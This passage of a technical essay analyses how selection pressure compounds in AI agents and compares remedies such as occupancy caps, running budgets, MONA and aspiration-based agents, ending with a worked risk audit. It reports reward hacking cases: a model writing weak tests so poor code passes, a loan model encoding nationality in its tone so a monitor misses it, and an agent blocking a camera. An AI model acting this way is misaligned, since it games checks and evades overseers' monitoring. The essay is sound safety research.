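- For every other state $s$, $v \le \sum_{t,a} r(t)\,\phi(t,a) - \frac{\eta}{Z_P(s)}\sum_a \phi(s,a)$.

The last line covers each of the adversary's options, and each option puts the whole penalty on a single state. To impose a fixed cap instead, we replace that line with $\sum_a \phi(s,a) \le M\,Z_P(s)$ and maximize the reward directly. In either case, the agent's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s,a)$ divided by the total time in $s$.

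The boiler needs only eight values of $\phi$, one for each combination of four levels and two actions. In general, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts a state describes, and thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview of the research programme, makes the same point about any realistic model of the world.

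### Harm that depends on history

The occupancy bound assumes that each state has its own penalty and that these penalties add up over time. Suppose that repeated changes of pressure wear out the boiler's metal, and that it cracks if the agent raises the pressure 50 times within the first 100 steps. The human operator raises it that often in about one in $10^{23}$ episodes. The capped agent does so in every episode, because it always raises the pressure at level 0 and so never releases it twice in a row. The four states don't include the amount of wear, so the cap doesn't limit the wear.

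The designer can fix this by putting the relevant history into the state. The boiler's state could include the step number and the number of raises so far, up to step 100. The operator would then almost never reach the states with 50 raises, and the cap would keep the agent out of them almost as reliably. This takes thousands of states instead of four, and the designer has to think of metal fatigue in advance.

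A designer who can't list the ways history might matter could store the complete history in the state. Each state then corresponds to one beginning of a trajectory, and the occupancy cap becomes a limit of $M$ on every trajectory's probability ratio. This restores the full protection of whole-trajectory selection, but it also brings back the smaller gains, and the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

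Discounting weakens the protection against late harm. With $\lambda = 0.99$, everything after step 460 makes up less than 1% of discounted time, so an agent could avoid level 3 until then and stay there forever afterwards without exceeding a 1% cap on occupancy. If the agent could never leave level 3, the cap would limit the chance of reaching it by step 100 to 2.7%, but would put no useful limit on the chance of reaching it by step 460. The discount factor therefore has to suit how long the agent will run.

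### Errors in the model and the measurements

The linear program treats the transition probabilities as known. Suppose the boiler's release valve jams whenever the pressure reaches level 3, but the designer's model omits this. Under this model, the operator would spend 0.1% of discounted time at level 3 and the capped agent 1%, but the real figures would be 8% and 48%. The ratio happens to stay below 10, but the harm is far greater than the designer agreed to.

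The designer also needs the base policy's occupancy, which for a human operator usually comes from records. Rare states matter most here and are the hardest to measure. In 1,000 independent observations of the operator, we expect to see level 3 once. There is a 37% chance of never seeing it, in which case the estimate is zero and the program forbids the agent from going there. There is a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice. The estimate is then at least 0.2%, and a nominal cap of 10 lets the agent spend 20 or more times as long at level 3 as the operator does. Getting the estimate within about 10% takes around 100,000 observations.

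As with the pessimistic base policy, underestimates are safe, so a designer should use an occupancy estimate that is very probably below the true value. However, the agent may then lose access to useful states that appear too rarely in the records.

Partial observation causes a similar problem. Suppose the pressure gauge shows only "high" for levels 2 and 3. The operator spends 1% of discounted time at these two levels combined, so a cap of 10 on the gauge reading allows the agent up to 10%. An agent that always raises the pressure when the gauge shows "high" could pass an audit of the gauge readings while spending nearly all of that 10% at level 3, about 99 times as much time as the operator spends there.

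### Extensions to learning agents

Kosoy planned to extend quantilal control to agents that have to learn how their environment works, and to environments they can only partly observe. Learning raises the problem of traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. If one of two buttons leads to permanent disaster, an agent can't safely find out which by trying both. Kosoy planned to use the base policy as a source of information about traps, assuming that it rarely falls into them. An agent that stayed within an occupancy cap would then fall into traps at most a limited number of times as often as the base policy does.

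These extensions appear not to have been carried out. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions quantilization as a possible application and as a special case of a broader theory that uses sets of probability distributions. It treats traps as an open problem and notes that, with traps, even approximating the best policy under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, including when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses about its environment. The efficient algorithm for quantilal control therefore depends heavily on knowing the process in advance.

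Kosoy has published a different method for unknown environments, delegative reinforcement learning. As *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains, the agent either acts or hands the decision to a human at each step, and it hands over less often as it learns which actions the human might take. The proof assumes that the human never falls into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and otherwise follows an algorithm that works well when no catastrophe is possible. Quantilal control would assume, more realistically, that the human falls into a trap rarely rather than never, but it applies only to an agent that already has an accurate model of its environment.

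## Choosing among the other remedies

Quantilal control needs an accurate model of the environment, and whole-plan selection needs a way to judge plans before acting. The other remedies need less. A running budget and a fixed anchor limit the total amount of selection. Aspiration-based designs and myopic training with approval change what the agent selects for, and delegation leaves some decisions to a person.

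### A running budget

The running product of probability ratios appeared earlier as a repair for bad luck in whole-plan selection, but it works with any selection rule. Let $M$ be the largest total factor that the designer accepts, say 100, and start the product at 1. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Divide $M$ by the product so far. The result is the allowance.
2. Choose a distribution over actions in which no action's probability exceeds the allowance times its probability under the original base policy.
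3. Draw an action and multiply the product by that action's ratio.

When the allowance falls to 1, only the base policy satisfies the limit, so the agent must either copy it or hand over to a person.

At the end of the episode, the product equals the probability ratio of the whole trajectory, so the expected hidden cost is at most $M$ times the base policy's. This bound covers harm that depends on the whole episode. It also holds if the agent decides when to stop, a case in which no fixed $q$ below 1 can guarantee it.

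The product can also fall. Suppose the base policy chooses between a bold and a cautious action with equal probability, and the agent picks the bold one 90% of the time. A bold action multiplies the product by 1.8, while a cautious one multiplies it by 0.2, which frees up allowance for later actions. The bound still holds because the agent starts with the cautious action only a fifth as often as the base policy does. A stricter designer can choose not to restore any allowance when the product falls.

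The agent has to apply the limit before it draws. Suppose the budget has run out, but the program still draws from the 90% rule, rejects any bold action and redraws from the base policy. The cautious action then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, which is 1.1 times its probability under the base policy. A run of 100 cautious actions is about 14,000 times as likely as under the base policy. The log must also include selection that happens outside the model. If the agent keeps the best of four candidates, the program can count a factor of 4 against the budget without calculating the exact ratio.

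A running budget enforces a limit but uses it inefficiently. In the earlier example of 100 steps with independent, normally distributed scores, an agent that quantilizes at $q = 0.5$ reaches a product of 64 after six steps, uses the rest on a seventh selection at $q = 0.64$, and imitates the base policy for the remaining 93. It gains about 5.4 standard deviations of a single step's score. Spreading the same factor of 100 evenly across all the steps gains 9.9, and using it for one selection among whole trajectories gains 26.7.

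An agent that saves its budget can select strongly at the end. If the full factor of 100 is left before the last action, the agent can take with certainty an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, or raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to one in 10,000. The bound for the episode already covers this, but the last action is often irreversible, such as sending a payment or publishing a program. A designer can also cap the ratio of each action at 2, so that most of the unused budget expires. The budget also shouldn't carry over into the next episode.

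All this assumes that the original base policy is trustworthy in every state the agent reaches. A learned predictor may not be, and the pessimistic base policy addresses this problem. Returning to the base policy in the middle of a plan can also go badly. A trading agent might run out of budget with half of a hedge in place, and a model of an ordinary trader may be unable to complete it.

Some planners budget for risks or costs that someone has specified. The planner in *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) limits the probability of failure and switches to a certified fallback when no plan meets the limit. If it has no fallback, it takes the least risky continuation, which can exceed the limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining budget part of the agent's state and uses it to rule out actions. A budget on probability ratios also covers hidden costs, but it needs the base policy's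 probability for every action.

### Keeping the original anchor through training

A fixed anchor applies the same idea to training rounds. The developer measures every later model against the original base policy, so the limit on the total doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Mixing original data into each round also stops the growth.

Limiting the total factor also limits capability. If the original model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a total factor of 100 allows a success rate of at most 10%. A success rate of 90% requires a factor of at least 900. More rounds can bring the model closer to the best policy within the limit, and new reward models can correct old errors, but neither raises the maximum success rate.

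Developers therefore tend to abandon the anchor when training starts to improve results, as in the long reasoning runs described earlier. This is reasonable if the reward exactly checks a mathematical answer, but much harder to defend if the reward is a proxy and the developer still describes each round as mild.

A developer who needs a stronger base policy can train the original model on human demonstrations of the task and keep the result fixed as the base policy. Alternatively, the developer can test an optimized model directly and then accept it as the new base policy. If testers see no disasters in $N$ independent episodes, they can be 95% confident that the disaster rate per episode is below about $3/N$, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a disaster. The testers must also be able to recognize the harm, and people tend to miss harm that is hidden.

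### Training on approval instead of outcomes

An anchor treats all departures from the base policy alike. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that distance from an initial policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that the penalty is hard to tune if the overseer can't detect the misbehaviour the penalty is meant to prevent.

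Their alternative, developed at Google DeepMind, is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to set up a later payoff that nobody foresaw. MONA trains each action only on

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must judge this in advance, without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

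MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the undeserved reward requires a combination of at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this can happen and used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code passed. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA got less measured reward but wrote better code. The results cover ten runs of each method.

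The same model also reviewed synthetic loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The correct answer matched nationality in every case and the sign of the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing identical finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never triggered. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, performance fell sharply for this model but not for the MONA-trained model, which scored roughly as well as possible without nationality.

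The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. An agent that optimized only one step ahead didn't learn this trick, while agents with longer horizons did. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had already learned it.

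Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for a neural-network version of this agent. The hacking rate was 91.5% after ordinary training and 0% after MONA with perfect approval. Heath confirmed the published data but did not independently rerun that training. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned classifiers. The best run showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so these runs are weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

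### How approval can go wrong

The source of the approval matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task where a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. Hacking returned because the agent learned to word the summary so that the frozen model could infer the nationality, though no one intended this.

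The possible designs differ in how much approval depends on outcomes. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer personally finished the task. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The least restrictive overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

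MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. It doesn't rule out multi-step hacks either, since an agent may stumble on one whose early steps happen to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks like a blunder. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring instead.

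Repeated approval can compound under MONA, which takes the most approved action at every step and so places no limit on probability ratios. In the three-choice example, an overseer who always approves of a 1 gets 111 every time, just as with per-step quantilization. MONA prevents this only if the overseer foresees that a third 1 would be a disaster.

How fast errors build up depends on where they occur. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the exact value of letting an expert policy take over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. We can extend this to approval with errors. Let value include hidden cost, and suppose the approval of every action is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The chosen action may be overrated by $\varepsilon$ and the expert's action underrated by $\varepsilon$, so each step loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with letting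 the expert take over immediately. Over $T$ steps,

$$V_{\text{MONA}} \ge V_{\text{expert}} - 2\varepsilon T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.2. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, which is far better than the exponential growth of the cost bound. But the overseer has to be accurate about every action in every situation the agent reaches. An overseer who is accurate only on average over human behaviour gives no such protection, because the agent seeks out the actions that the overseer overrates. The overseer might well overrate requests for a little more computer access, since each one looks useful.

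Optimization through approval can also compound across training rounds. Suppose that after each round the overseer bases approval on the exact value of letting the latest agent continue. The first round makes the last action of an episode optimal for the proxy, the next round does the same for the last two actions, and after $T$ rounds the whole policy matches the one ordinary reinforcement learning would ideally find. The overseer can avoid this only by continuing to judge actions by plans that a person understands, which serve as a different kind of fixed anchor.

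### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig, of the research institute PIK in Potsdam, and his co-authors address the pressure for higher scores with aspiration-based agents. These agents try to make the expected total equal a target, or fall within a target range, instead of maximizing it.

The agent begins by working out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. At every step it then does the following:

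1. It moves the current target into each action's range, if the target lies outside it.
2. It picks one action whose adjusted target is at or below the current target and one whose adjusted target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. When it sees the next state, it sets a new target at the same relative position within that state's range as the old one had within the action's range.

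*Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates the rule with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Suppose the target is 2.5.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|
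| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can meet the target exactly by taking the bus, so it may do so with certainty. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. The robot then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the robot buys none. The expected total is $\tfrac23 \times 3.75 = 2.5$. The robot could also have walked and bought three apples with probability 5/6, and stayed at home with probability 1/6.

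The expected total is guaranteed to equal the target for any number of steps if the initial target is within the feasible range, the model of the environment is correct, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end. The mixture preserves the target when the agent acts, and the rescaling preserves it on average over the possible next states. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several measures at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each.

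Subtracting the reward received so far from the target can fail, though it looks simpler. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives an example with a target of 10. On one branch, the agent receives 15 at once and would then need to lose 5, which is impossible. On the other, it reaches exactly 10. The average is 12.5 because the agent doesn't aim below 10 on the second branch to offset the excess on the first.

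This guarantee covers only the measures that the designer specified, so it does not limit harm that those measures miss. For example, an agent could meet a target for global temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The update rule prevents this only if the agent picks moderate actions in the second step, but the rule allows any choice there.

In the three-choice example, an agent with a target of 2 that breaks ties with a coin flip produces 011 half the time and 110 and 101 a quarter of the time each. It never produces 111, but it produces 011 four times as often as the base policy does. If it instead prefers a 1 whenever the target allows, it always produces 110, eight times as often as the base policy does. The agent no longer maximizes the score, but its probability ratios can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

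The extra freedom can also help. Dima and colleagues suggest using it to favour actions that keep the KL divergence from a default policy low. A running budget could set a firm limit on that divergence, though the agent might then miss its target. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* therefore describes the approach as largely complementary to quantilization.

Training such an agent from experience has proved difficult. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising results on repeated choices among slot-machine-like options, but poor ones in more complex settings. An aspiration-based agent needs accurate values for all the ranges, whereas a maximizer only needs to know which action is best. In these experiments, underestimates made the agent maximize at first and overshoot its target.

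### Delegating risky decisions

The remedies so far leave the agent to act alone in situations nobody has seen before. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets it hand such decisions to a human adviser to avoid traps, which an agent can't safely discover by trial and error. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most earlier theory either assumed there were no traps or accepted many fatal mistakes during training.

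With Kosoy's method, an agent facing two buttons, one of them fatal, can let an adviser choose and watch which one the adviser presses. The agent learns that this button is safe and can press it unaided next time. The method has a proven bound on regret when the true environment is one of finitely many candidates, each with finitely many states. The proof assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap.

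An agent that repeats whatever the adviser might do can make a rare action far more common. If the adviser never takes a fatal action, the agent won't either, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. But if the adviser has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking one, this protection fails, and the agent also needs a limit on how much it can multiply the adviser's probabilities.

Delegation directly lowers the selection count when the adviser's behaviour is the base policy, because each decision the adviser makes contributes a factor of 1. For a per-step quantilizer at $q = 0.5$, handing over 14 of 20 decisions cuts the worst-case factor from about a million to 64. This reduction requires the adviser to choose the action themselves. If the adviser picks the best-looking of ten proposals from the agent, the decision is still a best-of-10 search, with a human scoring the options.

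The method fails if the agent doesn't recognize that a situation is risky, or if its earlier actions have led to a situation the adviser doesn't understand. A running budget helps with the first problem because it can trigger a handover even when the agent sees no danger. It can't make the adviser competent in an unfamiliar situation, so the handover should happen while a person can still understand what is going on.

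No single remedy covers every way that selection accumulates. For example, limiting the model's training doesn't restrict a search that runs outside the model, and limiting $n$ doesn't restrict repeated training.

| Remedy | Source of compounding it addresses | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running budget | Repeated selection within an episode | The base policy's probability for every action | Agent can save its budget for one decisive action |
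| Fixed anchor | Repeated rounds of training | An original policy that can already do the task sometimes | Ceiling on capability |
| Mixing in original data | Retraining on selected outputs | A large share of original data in every round | Slower improvement |
| Limits on $n$ | Search while the agent works | A count of every choice among candidates | Limits multiply if the search selects at every step |
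| MONA | Multi-step plans that exploit future rewards | An overseer who can foresee an action's value | Approval errors add up, and one-step hacks remain |
| Aspiration-based agent | Pressure for a higher score at every step | Accurate ranges of achievable totals | No limit on probability ratios |
| Delegation | Agent's own choices in risky, unfamiliar states | An adviser who avoids traps | Agent may not recognize the risk |
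| Pessimistic base policy | Optimization against errors in a learned base policy | Candidates that include the true demonstrator | No practical way to compute it |
| Quantilal control | Long episodes where harm depends on the current state | An accurate model of the environment | Misses harm that depends on history |

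## Adding up all the selection in one agent: a worked audit

An agent can combine selection in training, selection during search and selection among finished results, and an audit has to put them into one total. Take an invented coding agent, whose original base policy is a model of how experienced programmers work. Its designers added three layers of selection:

1. They trained it through three rounds of best-of-8. In each round, the current model carried out eight complete episodes per task, the proxy score picked the best one, and the next model learned to reproduce the winners.
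2. At each of 50 steps, the finished agent draws four candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score.
3. It works through each task 16 times in a sandbox and submits the program from the highest-scoring run.

Suppose a disaster is a submitted program that later destroys customers' data, and that the base policy would submit such a program in one of every million episodes.

### The rule for combining layers

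Each layer has a largest factor by which it can raise the probability of any complete episode, compared with the distribution that the layer starts from. The total factor is at most the product of these factors, so the total maximum divergence is at most the sum of the layers' maximum divergences.

| Layer | Largest factor | Maximum divergence (nats) | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training rounds of best-of-8 | $8^3 = 512$ | 6.2 | 3.6 |
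| Best of 4 at each of 50 steps | $4^{50} \approx 1.3\times10^{30}$ | 69.3 | 31.8 |
| Best of 16 episodes | 16 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | about $10^{34}$ | 78.3 | 37.3 (not a valid limit) |

The more reassuring total in the last column isn't a valid limit, because KL divergences don't add across layers, just as they don't add across training rounds. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that the family of divergences that includes KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If only the final layer is entered as a KL divergence, the valid limit is 77.4 nats.

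Within an episode, the composition rule for maximum divergence in *Shifted Composition III* (2024) uses the worst case over histories, whereas the KL chain rule uses the average. An auditor therefore needs to know the length of the longest possible episode. Beirami and colleagues prove a KL limit for block-by-block selection that depends on the average number of blocks. But if episodes average 50 steps and some last 200, the second layer alone allows a maximum divergence of 277 nats.

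The auditor also has to ask whether the designers used the step-level search to produce the training episodes. For this agent, they didn't. If they had, each round would have taught the model to reproduce the results of the search, and the total would be 286 nats.

### What the total says about disasters

With a factor of $10^{34}$, the cost bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome is far above 1, so it gives no guarantee. The actual probability can also be very high. In the earlier example of 20 bold steps, step-level search alone raised the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 27%. If the bold run also scores highest at the end, choosing the best of 16 runs raises it to 99.4%, even without any training.

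Without the step-level search, the total is 9.0 nats, a factor of 8,192, and the limit on the disaster rate is 0.82% per episode. That limit is nearly exact in the worst case, where one scorer does all the ranking and the disaster scores highest. The agent is then equivalent to best-of-8,192, and the true rate is 0.816%.

The numbers of rounds, steps and candidates are exact because they come from the design. The factor of 8,192 is an upper bound that assumes perfect distillation. The auditor has to measure the base rate, and this is the hardest part of the audit.

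*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as unable to reach probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared alternatives on small models and found that importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, worked best. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and reweights them. This can estimate harm rates around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples, but that isn't enough here. If testers could show only that the base rate is below one in 10,000, the limit for the agent without step-level search would be 82%. A 50-step episode is probably also harder to measure than a single response.

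Even 0.82% is high for an agent in regular use, because the upper bound on the expected number of disasters reaches 1 after 122 episodes. To keep the lifetime risk below 5% over 10,000 episodes, the designers would need a base rate below about six in ten billion.

The limit covers harm from the submitted program. Harm during the sandbox runs, such as an attack on another computer, needs a separate count that includes all 16 runs.

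### Which change helps most

To see what we lose with each change, suppose again that every step adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy score, with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The figures below are average gains over the base policy. They are approximate for designs that combine training with step-level selection.

| Design | Total (nats) | Limit on disaster rate | Gain in proxy score |
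|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 78.3 | none | about 65 |
| No training rounds | 72.1 | none | 60 |
| No choice among 16 episodes | 75.6 | none | about 56 |
| Step-level search at only three steps | 13.2 | 52% | 27 to 30 |
| Best of 64 episodes, no step-level search | 10.4 | 3.3% | 29 |
| Step-level veto of the worst 2% | 10.0 | 2.2% | 27 to 29 |
| No step-level search | 9.0 | 0.82% | 27 |

Removing the step-level search reduces the total by far the most, since it accounts for 89% of the nats, but it also loses more than half of the gain. Weakening the search to best of 2 at every step isn't enough, because that still leaves 43.7 nats. Removing either of the other layers makes the agent worse at its task without producing a useful bound.

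The designers can recover a little of the gain by using the same computation to sample whole episodes. The original search draws 3,200 steps per task, enough for 64 episodes.

The three training rounds would gain about 22 alone, but they add only about 5 on top of the search. A model that has perfectly learned whole-episode selection stops selecting for a higher score once a run is far enough ahead, as the whole-trajectory agent did after two ones in the three-choice example.

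A higher proxy score may also be worth less than it appears. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true gain a scorer's training data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scorer learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given task. For a KL budget of $K$ nats, the true gain is at most

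$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ therefore gains nothing. Measured in standard deviations of the base policy over whole episodes, the agent gains 3.8 without step-level search and 9.2 with it. For these to be true gains, $pM$ would have to be at least 690 in the first case and about $10^{18}$ in the second. The second figure is surely too high, because the model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about other responses, whereas a real scorer can generalize from one program to another. But it's still a good reason to ask what evidence supports the highest scores.

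Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and choosing among up to 8,192 responses, the same factor as in the audit. The best true score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although for the smallest scorer a plain logarithm fitted about as well. A large reward model supplied the "true" scores, so the result still needs to be tested with human judges.

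### How real systems depart from the calculation

When distillation is imperfect, the training layer's 6.2 nats is an estimate rather than a limit, even if the training data is filtered. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote the training examples, and about 1.2% of those left after filtering still contained reward hacking. If a student hacked at that rate and the hacks scored highest, choosing the best of 16 outputs would raise the rate to 17.6%. More troublingly, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents picked up a teacher's unsafe trait from filtered examples that didn't show it. The paper suggests that distillation may move the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

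Some developers use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them. This is also a form of selection, but it has no $n$ to put into the table. In one setting in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher gave high scores to pathological responses that were rare in the starting model, and training amplified them until performance collapsed. For a model trained this way, it makes more sense to measure the student's disaster rate directly and multiply it only by the factors for later layers.

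The bound still holds when candidates are correlated, provided each candidate by itself follows the model's distribution. Developers often violate that condition to get more variety. Suppose the model takes a rare action once in 1,000 steps and otherwise takes one standard action. Sampling at a temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, makes the rare action 31 times as likely before the agent chooses among the candidates. This increase is a separate layer of optimization, and in this case it's larger than the effect of choosing among four candidates.

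Using different scorers doesn't change the bound either, but it can greatly change the actual risk. If the training scorer ranks the disaster highest and the final judge gives it an average score, the last layer adds no risk, and the disaster rate without step-level search stays near 0.05% instead of 0.8%. If the final judge ranks disasters lowest, choosing among 16 runs almost eliminates them. The designers can't assume this, because scorers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

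Real harm can also stay far below the limit. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), repeated selection on a numeric grade produced agents that hacked rewards less often on 38 held-out test cases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of step-level selection. Its simulated robot chose among up to 75 candidate movements as often as 40 times per episode, which allows about 173 nats of selection. Even with errors deliberately added to the simulator that scored the candidates, safety violations over all 60 tasks fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator, they fell to 4.5%.

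### Signs that compounding has gone wrong

The clearest sign of too much selection is a proxy score that keeps rising while an independent judge's score falls. When Khattar and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 5 to 75 in a frying-pan placement task, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while an accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on mathematics problems follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as n grows.

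A more capable agent doesn't necessarily tolerate more selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) found that larger and smaller policies had similar gaps between proxy and true scores, and that their true scores peaked at a similar KL divergence.

Another sign is a sequence that looks strange even though each action in it looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind that the company's evaluations had missed, which led it to monitor whole trajectories. In a simulated medical example from *Correlated Proxies*, the proxy score rewards saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than its base policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions did not improve on the base policy's true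 score, while penalizing differences in the states reached reduced the loss by about a third. An auditor should therefore compare the states the two policies reach as well as their actions.

A safety filter that raises no alarm can also be a bad sign. Khattar and colleagues reused the same saved decisions and let the robot choose only movements that its scorer predicted to be safe. The number of decisions where the chosen movement was unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In these cases, the search had found unsafe movements that the scorer wrongly predicted to be safe, so the filter raised no alarm.

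Some problems are visible before training starts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* sorted the starting model's responses into ten groups by the teacher's score. The higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers in a setting where training worked, but fewer in the one that collapsed. Any developer can check for this with little effort by reading the top-scoring tenth of responses.

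### Questions for the developer

- Which model is the original base policy, and can an assessor still run it? Without it, nobody can measure the total divergence.
- How many times can the system select in its longest episode? The count should include searches inside tools and by other agents that it calls.
- How many rounds of training selected on a score, and did the training episodes already use search?
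- Do candidates come from the model at its ordinary settings, or does the system change the temperature or the prompt to get variety?
- Are there retry loops without a fixed limit? If a loop on a given task stops at attempt $m$, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{m-1}$ (zero if the first attempt succeeds) is an estimate of its divergence that Beirami and colleagues prove correct on average. For a loop that accepts anything above a threshold, this is also the maximum divergence.
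- Which scorer does each layer use, and which judge has never influenced any selection? Once developers select on a judge's scores, they need a new one for the audit.
- What happens to the independent judge's score and to the rate of harm as the number of candidates increases from one to the value in use, and then beyond it? The results should list each type of task separately, because an average can hide a reversal. In one group of robot tasks, violations rose from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 candidates, although Khattar and colleagues picked out that group because it showed the effect.
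- How did the developer measure the base disaster rate, over how many complete episodes, and would the testers have recognized a disaster?
- How many episodes will the agent run in its lifetime, and what can carry over from one to the next?
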